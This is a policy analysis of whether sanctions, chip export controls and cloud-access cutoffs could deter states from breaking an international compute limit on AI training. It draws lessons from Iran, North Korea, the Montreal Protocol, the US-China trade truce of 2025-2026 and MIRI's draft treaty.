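In June 2025 the IAEA Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States later bombed three nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. That summer the Europeans offered to extend the snapback deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors return and accounted for its enriched uranium. They decided Iran had not done enough and gave notice on 28 August. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September on terms for resuming inspections, but the Europeans were not satisfied. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only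 four votes on 19 September. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision by six months also won only four votes a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

Snapback worked as intended, since Russia and China could not stop it. But both governments called it invalid, and the clause could not make them enforce the sanctions. China was by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil. In the short run, carrying out the threat also made verification worse. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites that autumn, but they could not check the bombed enrichment plants or Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. On 20 November the Board demanded more information, and Iran responded by declaring the Cairo terms void.

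The expiry date helps explain why the Europeans acted when they did. As it approached, they had to either use the threat or lose it, even though a few more months of talks might have restored some inspections. The parties to an AI agreement could avoid this by giving the clause no expiry date. They could also allow sanctions to return in parts. Snapback restored all the sanctions at once, which left the Europeans with little to threaten afterwards.

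Iran had also learned in 2018 that complying would not protect it from American sanctions. In advice published by CNAS, Miller argues that deterrence requires credible threats of severe penalties and assurance that states that comply will not be punished, and that the United States has undermined this assurance. He recommends making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, for instance with government export credits and clearer rules on what business is legal. He also recommends treating nuclear limits separately from other disputes, so that a state that accepts the limits does not remain under sanctions for something else.

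### North Korea and the acceptance of isolation

In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors examine two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the NPT. The next year, while the United States was seeking UN sanctions, it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, thought the threat of sanctions had been instrumental. But the United States was also considering air strikes, so it is hard to separate the effect of that threat from the effect of possible military action.

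The freeze lasted about eight years. It collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006 and its sixth in 2017. By the end of that year, the Security Council had banned most of North Korea's main exports, including coal, iron, seafood and textiles. The country's recorded exports to China fell by nearly 90 percent in 2018, but it kept its weapons.

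North Korea had almost no trade with the United States to lose. It relied on China, which never cut it off completely because Beijing feared the collapse of a neighbour. North Korea's government could also make ordinary people bear the hardship, as it had during the famine of the 1990s. In 2011 NATO helped rebels overthrow Muammar Qaddafi, eight years after he had given up Libya's weapons programme. North Korean officials said that his mistake had been to disarm, and no offer of trade would remove their fear of being overthrown if they did the same.

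Enforcement of the sanctions on North Korea also depended on cooperation between the major powers, and it weakened as their relations worsened. Russia and China vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 a Russian veto ended the UN panel that had monitored violations.

### The Montreal Protocol

The threat in the Montreal Protocol was more successful and involved no military force. This 1987 treaty limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members also had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. The bans extended to certain products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it was respecting the limits. Almost every country soon joined, so members hardly had to use the bans. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty.

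The economist Scott Barrett explained this success in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*. Without trade restrictions, each country would have an incentive to stay out, because it would still benefit from the ozone layer that others were protecting and might attract the factories they were closing. The restrictions reversed this incentive once enough countries had joined. Suppose joining costs a country 10, and staying out costs it 30 multiplied by the members' share of the world market. If the members represent a quarter of the market, staying out costs 7.5, so the country stays out. If they represent two-thirds, staying out costs 20, so the country joins, which raises the cost of staying out for the remaining countries.

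The drafters made sure the treaty would start above any such tipping point. It could not take effect until at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. The countries that make advanced AI chips and the machines for producing them already control more than two-thirds of their market, so a treaty among them could put strong pressure on most others to join.

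Barrett also explains why other governments believed the threat. Punishing an outsider usually harms the country imposing the penalty, but these bans also protected members' industries from competitors that did not bear the cost of the limits, so members had an interest in carrying them out. A ban on selling AI chips to countries outside an agreement would similarly keep dangerous development from moving there, though chipmakers would still lose sales.

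The Montreal Protocol is an imperfect comparison for limits on AI. Rich countries stood to avoid many cases of skin cancer at a fairly low cost, chemical companies were developing substitutes, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries to give up CFCs. No country could gain military dominance by making CFCs. The trade bans were also aimed at countries outside the agreement, and the parties treated members that broke the rules more gently. When Russia missed its deadline in the 1990s, the other parties restricted its exports but also helped arrange money to close its factories, much as the managerial school would recommend.

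Exposing a violation was sometimes enough to curb it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later used data from monitoring stations to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell without any trade penalty. But China's leaders had little interest in protecting a few makers of insulating foam. A government would have a stronger interest in protecting a secret AI project that it ran itself.

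### What separates the successes from the failures

The threats worked best before the target had committed itself. A government loses little prestige by dropping an idea nobody has heard about, but ending a running programme disappoints its scientists, its officers and perhaps the public. The low success rate Miller found for imposed sanctions fits this pattern, as does Pakistan's decision after India had tested. An AI agreement would need to have the threat in place before states had built the data centres and organisations for a forbidden project.

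The countries whose threats worked also still had something to withhold. South Korea stood to lose loans and military protection, and countries outside the Montreal Protocol stood to lose access to a large market. By contrast, Pakistan had already lost most American aid, Iran was already under American sanctions, and North Korea had hardly any trade with the United States to lose.

States also had to believe that complying would spare them the penalties. Joining the Montreal Protocol reliably ended the trade bans against a country, but the United States restored its sanctions on Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran had kept its promises. Coe similarly argues that American offers of rewards failed to sway France and Pakistan because both expected to get the benefits whether or not they stopped.

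Whether a country kept up its pressure also depended on its other interests. The United States eased its pressure on Pakistan after 1979 and again after 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Under an AI agreement, a major member would probably also want a violator's support in an unrelated crisis at times.

None of these cases involved an attempt to deter a superpower with sanctions. The NPT let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons, including the United States and the Soviet Union, keep them. The states that gave way were mostly smaller ones that depended on the sender or on the market it controlled, so they are a better guide to Malaysia's likely response than to China's.

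## Would a major power believe the threat?

Before it breaks a limit on AI, a government will try to work out whether the state threatening sanctions (the sender) would impose them. It will consider how much the sender would lose by doing so, whether the sender's companies and legislators would accept that, and whether allies would join in. It will also look at what the sender did the last time a state defied it, and at whether complying would spare it from sanctions. A small state that depends on the sender may give way even if it has doubts on several of these points. A major power can retaliate, which gives the sender another reason to hold back.

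### Companies, legislators and allies

The less a country trades with the target of its sanctions, the less it loses by cutting off that trade, but the less it has to threaten. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (December 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Beijing therefore has little reason to doubt that Washington would be willing to end the remaining sales, but it would not lose much if they ended. According to a former congressman writing in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. That is far more than the 200,000 that Jeffrey Kessler had predicted for all of 2025, though the two counts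 may cover different chips.

Chip companies have blocked restrictions before. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have let American buyers claim AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. A year later the mood in Congress had changed, partly because of a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three tougher measures to the new defence bill, which still had to pass.

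An angry legislature makes punishment for a violation more likely. But if it bans chip sales to China whatever China does, the ban only restricts China's access to chips and gives it no reason to comply with the limits.

Allies have their own losses to consider. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, expected about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and one of the three American measures would press foreign equipment makers to follow American rules. China has also shown it will pressure allies directly. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's plants in China, which European carmakers relied on. Beijing agreed to let the shipments resume only as part of a truce with Washington.

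### What a retreat does to the next threat

In *Sending a Message* (2013), Timothy Peterson studied American sanctions threats from 1971 to 2000. According to *US Backdowns Undermine Sanctions*, a summary of the study, there is strong evidence that when the United States backed down from a threat against a state that resisted, targets it threatened soon afterward were less likely to give in as a result. The evidence that imposing sanctions on such a state made later targets more likely to give in is weaker.

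A statistically significant effect can still be small, and even a large change in belief affects a target's decision only if it crosses the threshold at which the target would comply. In the earlier example, a target that would gain 40 by defying a threat and lose 60 under a lasting sanction complies if it puts the chance of the sanction above 67 percent. If an American retreat elsewhere lowers its estimate from 70 to 60 percent, it will defy the threat, but if the estimate falls from 95 to 85 percent, it will still comply.

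The retreat and the next target's resistance may also share a cause. If Washington backs down because it is preoccupied with a war, the next target may resist because it can see the same war, whatever it thinks of American resolve.

Scholars of military crises have long argued about whether a country's reputation affects the credibility of its threats. In *What American Credibility Myth?* (2016), Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo defend the view that reputation matters. In their statistical work, they found that a country's past conduct was strongly related to its chance of facing a new dispute. *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) replies that the record of American threats does not fit the usual argument about reputation. It quotes the Russian editor Fyodor Lukyanov, who dismissed the idea that Obama's decision not to bomb Syria in 2013 had emboldened Putin to invade Ukraine.

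A threat's credibility may depend partly on how steady the threatening state's policy is. In the model in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori 2016), a state gains no useful reputation if its resolve is very likely to change between disputes. A smaller chance of change gives the state reason to build a reputation now, because it may be less determined later. After the reversals over the H20 and H200 chips, Beijing could reasonably decide that American conduct two years ago is a poor guide to what Washington will do next.

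### Why rivals resist threats that would hurt them

A rival may believe a threat completely and still defy it. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner gives two reasons why a state that expects further disputes with the sender fears conceding. The sender could use its gains to demand more, and it would have learned that threats work. Allies expect fewer disputes with each other, so they worry less about conceding.

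Suppose a target would gain 40 by breaking the limits and lose 60 from sanctions that are certain to follow. It yields if the sender is an ally. But if the sender is a rival, the target may hold out because it expects that conceding now would lose it another 30 in later disputes. Together with the 40 it would give up, that makes a loss of 70, which is more than the 60 it would lose from the sanctions.

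The same expectation makes the sender more willing to use sanctions. It will usually accept a damaging quarrel with an ally only if the ally would lose far more. Against a rival, it may accept substantial losses as long as the rival loses more, because the rival will be weaker in the next dispute. As a result, governments are most willing to sanction the states least likely to give in. Drezner contrasts South Korea, which gave up its plutonium plant under American pressure, with North Korea, which agreed to its freeze only in return for aid.

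An agreement on AI could reduce this problem if it bound both rivals, because China would lose little in later disputes by respecting a limit that the United States also respected. But an equal limit can still favour one side. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. A cap on the compute used to train any one model would leave the United States with about five times as much compute as China for everything else. Beijing might see compliance under threat as accepting that gap permanently.

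### The confrontation of 2025

The United States and China tested each other's threats several times in 2025. By March, President Donald Trump had raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 20 percent. His administration then added more than 50 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed organisations without a licence. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reports that they included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and six subsidiaries of Inspur, a large cloud computing company.

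In early April Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. China responded on 4 April by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earth elements, some of which go into the powerful magnets in cars and weapons. Within days, the US and China had each raised tariffs on the other above 100 percent. The US also restricted exports of the H20 chip to China that month.

At talks in Geneva in May, the two governments agreed to cut the tariffs for 90 days, but they soon accused each other of breaking the deal. The United States complained that China was issuing rare-earth licences too slowly, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it ran short of rare-earth magnets. China objected to a US warning that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could break US export rules. In late May the United States stopped sales of chip-design software and some aircraft engine parts to China. After another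 meeting in London in June, China approved more rare-earth exports, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July.

The dispute resumed on 29 September, when the United States issued the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often avoid the restrictions by trading through a subsidiary. The new rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties.

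On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its controls and claimed the right to license some foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff from 1 November, and controls on critical software. He and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, before the tariff or most of the new Chinese controls had taken effect.

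Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) reports the White House's account of the terms. China suspended its October controls for a year, promised general licences for rare earths, and agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies and buy more American soybeans. The United States gave up the threatened 100 percent tariff, suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and halved a 20 percent tariff that it had linked to the fentanyl trade.

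### When the suspensions fell due

The one-year suspensions ran out in November 2026. In late September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced a two-month extension of the truce, and both governments then extended their own measures.

| Suspended measure | Original end of the suspension | New end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
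| China's 24 percent tariff on American goods | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| The American Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

Neither government was satisfied. Bessent urged China to carry out its promises "fully and immediately". A former American official told The National that some people in the government thought China had promised too much and delivered too little (*China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026).

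A few days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, the United States announced a rule requiring operators of overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, saying the rule violated what the two leaders had agreed, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, but China still extended its suspension of the minerals ban five days later.

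On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, this time over excess manufacturing capacity. China again reserved the right to respond, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

### Who deterred whom?

China seems to have gained more from its threats in 2025. After it restricted rare earths, the United States cut its tariffs, lifted the software restrictions and suspended the Affiliates Rule. The Business Times credits the Chinese controls with helping to make Washington back down. But these were mostly cases of compellence, since China was trying to reverse measures the United States had already taken. China also suspended its own October controls in return. It may have feared the 100 percent tariff, or it may have announced the controls to have something to trade away.

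The months after Busan provide better evidence of deterrence. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reported in June that a US government committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not listed them. The department had added nobody to the list since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. According to a source, Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions. If so, China's power to restore its controls kept the United States from using one of its main economic weapons for about eight months. But Trump also wanted a lasting trade deal and might have held back for that reason alone.

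The data-centre rule shows the limits of this deterrence. The United States imposed the rule even though China could have restored its mineral controls within days. China then kept the controls suspended. It may be waiting for January, when the suspensions next expire, or it may have decided that another round would do it too much harm.

American threats also had a weak record. The tariffs and blacklists of the spring and summer did not deter China from widening its controls in October.

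### Does mutual dependence weaken the threats?

Suppose the United States is deciding whether to cut off chips to China after China has broken an AI limit. Let V be what Washington gains by upholding the limit, S the sales it gives up, R the harm China could do in return, and q the chance that China does it. Washington has reason to act only if

V > S + q × R

If V is 50, S is 10, R is 60 and q is 0.8, Washington expects to lose 58 by acting, which is more than V, so it does nothing. If it finds other sources of rare earths and R falls to 40, the expected loss falls to 42 and the threat becomes believable again. China can make the same calculation about punishing the United States.

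Mutual dependence also makes both sides more careful, but it restrains some acts more than others. Cutting off a supply is public and does immediate harm, so a government that does it can expect retaliation. A state can train a forbidden model in secret, without interrupting any trade. Fear of an economic fight might therefore restrain the state that wants to punish a violation more than the state that commits it.

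China's control of minerals gives an agreement a penalty that would hurt the United States, which chips alone cannot provide. The National, citing the International Energy Agency, reports that China produced 91 percent of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024. If Washington broke the limit, Beijing could withhold them. It could do the same if Washington cut off chips even though China had complied. So although American dependence on these minerals makes Washington less likely to punish a violation, it also makes Washington's promise not to punish a compliant China easier to believe.

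The parties could try to lower q by agreeing in advance which penalties are legitimate and treating retaliation against those penalties as a further violation. This would help most against a government that still valued the agreement as a whole, because one that had already decided to abandon it would have little reason to respect the rule.

### The threat over copied models

The United States has also threatened Chinese companies over distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Distillation is often legitimate, but in February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation lets a developer reach a given capability with less compute, so the threat concerns AI capabilities more directly than chip controls do.

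In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to punish companies that copy American AI models. As introduced, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the government 180 days to identify these companies. Officials would then vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, but only those that had copied models after this assessment was complete. This penalty is conditional, because a company that stopped in time would avoid the vote. The president could also freeze the American assets of any company identified, including those that had already stopped.

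The bill, H.R. 8283, is not law. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for Congress to pass it in mid-November, and it is not among the three measures that leaders cleared for the defence bill. Even if it passes, the Congressional Budget Office predicts that it would affect very few additional people and companies (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026).

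Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) defends letting the president decide whether to impose sanctions, because he can withhold them in return for better conduct. But he can also withhold them in return for something unrelated, such as rare earths. The administration could have put the accused companies on the Entity List under existing law, and the halt in listings suggests why it did not. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule weakens the threat further, since a listed company could carry on through a new subsidiary.

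Officials have nonetheless kept up public pressure. The White House promised in April to "explore a range of measures", and the State Department sent Beijing a formal message. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3 (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Moonshot has said K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

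These warnings do not seem to have stopped the copying. In September Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, among others. Anthropic may have looked at more companies or detected more of the activity, so the two totals do not show that copying increased.

Denial appears to have had more effect. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed the planned November release of its next flagship model partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot, which prefers to rent computing power abroad, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if the data-centre rule cuts it off completely, and it is already looking for more capacity in Europe. These accounts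 come from unnamed sources, but they agree with Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution. He told VOA, in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), that blocking distillation mainly slows updates to existing models, while limits on rented compute affect the large training runs behind new ones.

Moonshot depended on renting foreign data centres, and Washington could also have threatened to cut off that access if China broke a limit on AI. Washington restricted the rentals in November, so it has less access left to threaten.

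### Assurance that compliance will pay

China also needs a reason to think it would be better off complying, and the truce offers little reassurance. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) stresses that the United States has only suspended the rule and can restore it without further notice. A two-month reprieve does little for a company that plans years ahead. The suspension also depends on China's mineral exports, which the companies affected by the rule mostly cannot control. In an AI agreement, the parties could list the breaches that would stop chip deliveries and promise not to stop deliveries for any other reason.

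Beijing may also fear what the United States would do with the AI systems it builds. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how Washington could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest want to prevent a rival from attacking out of fear, but the same fear also affects sanctions, because a government that expects its rival to dominate it would have little reason to respect a limit in return for chips.

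The United States could make a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken. Suppose the damage would be 100 units, and an aggressive government would gain 1,000 by exploiting a decisive lead in AI. That government would make the promise, wait until it had the lead, and then break it. Since a peaceful government would also make the promise, Beijing could not tell from the promise which kind of government it faced. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add that even a sincere promise may not last, because new leaders take office and power may change the existing ones.

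They also discuss steps that would make the feared act very difficult or impossible. These would work whatever anyone intended, but some of the more effective ones may need technology that does not exist yet.

Partial reassurance may be enough if the rival is unsure that the danger is real. Suppose Beijing sees a 30 percent chance that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40 percent chance that Washington would then use that advantage against China. The overall risk to China is 6 percent. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 20 percent, the risk would fall to 3 percent, which Beijing might accept.

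A limit that also binds the United States would address China's fear more directly, because Washington would not build the system. Patell and Guest leave that option aside. The limit would reassure China only if Chinese inspectors could check American data centres as thoroughly as American inspectors checked Chinese ones.

### Threatening a third state together

Most of these difficulties would shrink if the United States and China jointly threatened a third state. Neither would lose much trade by cutting off a smaller economy, few such states could do them serious harm in return, and the target could not turn from one to the other for chips. The target would also have less reason to think the penalty was a pretext for helping one side in their rivalry.

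The threat's weak point is that both governments have to act. If the third state thinks each has an 80 percent chance of enforcing the penalty, and that they decide independently, the chance that both do so is 64 percent, too low to deter a target that needs at least 67 percent. If the two governments commit to acting together and check on each other, the chance could be close to 80 percent, and the target would comply. Each would also have to punish its own friends, which China was never fully willing to do with North Korea.

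A third state would also want assurance from the United States and China. It could reasonably suspect that two powers with large stocks of chips were using the agreement to keep others out, especially if inspectors visited its data centres more often than theirs. A joint threat also does not restrain the two powers, and most of the states it could deter are much further from being able to train a forbidden model than they are.

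## Could a penalty take effect before a violation is complete?

The United States and China would have to agree on a limit before they could jointly threaten a third state with sanctions for breaking it, and they have not agreed on one. No agreement in force caps the compute that countries may use to train AI.

At their summit in Washington in late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, which the American government now calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for serious AI incidents. The two sides were due to meet for the dialogue by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what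 each side would tell the other. In November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump's own position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that he and Xi both want regulations, but Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

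The specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to produce little more than a way to report incidents. One of them, Paul Triolo, thought a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. A government has some interest in explaining an accident like that, but a strong reason to keep quiet about a forbidden training run. Governments could still use the channel to request clarification, which Baker and colleagues suggest as a first response to an ambiguous finding.

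### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed proposal for a compute limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign it.

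| Activity | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
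| Running a chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared facilities under monitoring |

The limit of 16 chips gives inspectors more time. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s running efficiently would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. A state that wanted to train faster would have to gather a larger cluster outside the monitored sites, which would break the agreement before any training began. If it then trained above the cap without permission, the other parties would not have to prove its intent, because the draft treats such training as an attempt to build superintelligence.

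An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement. A state accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council ordered an inspection, the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If it found a violation, the Council could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". In a post about countries outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes responses that escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

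But the Council can act only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own data centres or a call for sanctions against themselves. These are the two states most able to break the limit, and each would mainly have to fear action by the other alone. The draft lets any party with credible evidence take protective actions on its own, and the Council reviews them afterwards. A clause like snapback, which takes effect unless the members agree to stop it, would remove the veto.

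Under the draft, states should try sanctions before protective actions, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A secret training run that is close to finishing is among the most time-sensitive violations, so in practice sanctions would mostly be for slower ones, such as refusing to declare chips or building an unmonitored chip factory. To stop fast violations, the draft relies on sabotage or force, which could both cause escalation.

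### Outsiders and states that leave

The draft would put pressure on states that never sign, even though they have broken no promise. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making them. Non-members could rent chips in member countries as long as inspectors monitored their use, though members could end that too. The MIRI team would also ban imports of AI services developed in non-member countries. States that joined would get access to the members' computing clusters, and poorer ones would get help with the costs of monitoring. The team considers it vital that every country with a very large number of advanced chips joins, and would use sanctions and visa bans against those that refused.

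These penalties are a form of compellence because they aim to make a state sign, and a government that gave in would have to do so publicly. The team cites North Korea as an example of how the world can treat a country that pursues dangerous technology, but the example is discouraging because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. The Montreal Protocol is the better precedent because its trade bans made staying out unattractive while most countries were still deciding whether to join.

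A state that wanted to leave MIRI's agreement would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and other equipment it could use to build superintelligence. After that, it would still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms close a gap in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets states prepare lawfully and then leave. However, a state that meant to cheat could announce its withdrawal and then refuse to give up its chips. The refusal would be easy to prove, but the other members would have to respond at once, because a year is long enough for three consecutive four-month training runs.

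A long notice period can also hurt a state that has kept its promises. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives a typical case in which a state might withdraw, where an outsider that was far behind obtains enough chips to train at the limit. Members would want to respond quickly, but a year's notice would delay them. An agreement with a fixed end date has a different weakness, because AI developers can spend the last months preparing to resume if they are confident that governments will not renew it.

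### The timing test

A penalty can stop a violation only if it starts to work before the violator has what it wants. Measured from the start of the violation, the condition is

detection time + decision time + time to bite < breakout time

Time to bite is how long the penalty takes, after governments decide on it, to make the violator stop or leave it unable to continue. Breakout time is how long the violator needs to secure the benefit.

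Suppose a state has secretly gathered about 24,000 H100s. At the rough rate used earlier, they would perform 10^26 operations in four months. Inspectors need two months to detect the run, governments need one month to agree on sanctions, and the sanctions need 12 months to do enough damage to change the state's mind. The whole response takes 15 months, so the run ends 11 months before the sanctions work. Agreeing on sanctions the day the run is detected would only shorten the response to 14 months. To stop the run after a three-month delay, the penalty would have to change the state's mind within a month.

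Governments would have more time if they could detect the preparations. According to Epoch AI figures cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest construction of a data centre for frontier AI so far took around four months, and the fastest planned one of gigawatt size will take 12. If construction itself broke the agreement and inspectors noticed it within two months, the violator would need eight months in the first case and 16 in the second. The 15-month response would be too late for the first and barely in time for the second. A state that already had a large data centre for permitted work could skip the construction.

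### When a late penalty still deters

A penalty that arrives too late to stop a violation may still deter it, because the state can work out beforehand what it would lose. Suppose the loss is 100 and arrives 15 months after the violation begins. If the state's leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year, they count it as about 89. With the earlier chances of punishment, 0.8 after a violation and 0.1 otherwise, the threat deters any violation worth less than 62 to them, compared with 70 if the penalty were immediate. Even at a discount rate of 30 percent, it deters violations worth less than 50.

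A late penalty is therefore enough if the violation brings only a limited gain, as a single run slightly above MIRI's cap probably would. By MIRI's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, so one more would hardly change the balance of power. The worry is that a state that went unpunished would go on to a larger violation.

If the gain from a violation is decisive, the threatened loss of trade will almost never outweigh it. To outweigh a gain of 1,000, the loss would have to be more than 1,600 at the lower discount rate, and few states have that much trade to lose.

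The violation can also protect the violator from punishment. A state with a far more capable model might be able to threaten devastating cyberattacks on anyone who sanctioned it, or learn to make the goods they withheld. If there is a 50 percent chance that it escapes punishment this way, the chance of punishment after a violation falls from 80 to 40 percent, and the threat of sanctions deters only violations worth less than 27. If the chance of escape is 90 percent, a violator faces only an 8 percent chance of punishment. A state that complies faces a 10 percent chance, so the threat of sanctions would give the state a small extra reason to cheat.

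### Faster penalties built on compute

Ordinary sanctions are slow because they have to affect the whole economy and then the decisions of a country's leaders, whereas cutting off compute directly affects the training run. The table again assumes two months for detection and one for the decision.

| Penalty | From the decision until training stops | From the start of the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
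| Broad economic sanctions | 12 months, if they work | 15 months |
| End to chip deliveries and servicing | Training can continue on installed chips | Too late |
| Closure of cloud access after 90 days' notice | 3 months | 6 months |
| Immediate closure of cloud access | Days | Just over 3 months |
| Refusal to renew 30-day chip licences | Up to 1 month | Up to 4 months |
| Refusal to renew 7-day chip licences | Up to a week | Up to 3¼ months |

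**Deliveries and servicing.** Governments can stop chip deliveries quickly under existing export laws. On 15 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, announced a rule on overseas data centres that also required licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect four days later, although some shipments already on their way could continue for 30 days. It had taken much longer to prepare, so an agreement would need its export bans drafted in advance.

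A halt in deliveries does not affect chips that the state already has, makes itself, or smuggles in, so it matters most while the state is still collecting chips. If the state in the example had only 18,000 of its 24,000 H100s when deliveries stopped, the run would take a little over five months instead of four.

Ending servicing would do even less in that time. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors and memory interrupted the run about 200 times in 54 days. If each fault had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have lost only about 3 percent of its chips in four months. The losses would add up over several years, and the chips would also fall behind newer ones.

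Because the measure is weak, using it by mistake would do little harm. A wrongly accused state would lose some months of deliveries, which the supplier could later make up. But for the same reason, a government might be tempted to stop deliveries over an unrelated trade dispute.

Closing cloud access can stop a run within days because the provider controls the machines. This needs no new technology, but the provider has to know who the customer is, and governments need the legal power to compel the provider to act. The November rule gives some indication of how far the United States has met both requirements.

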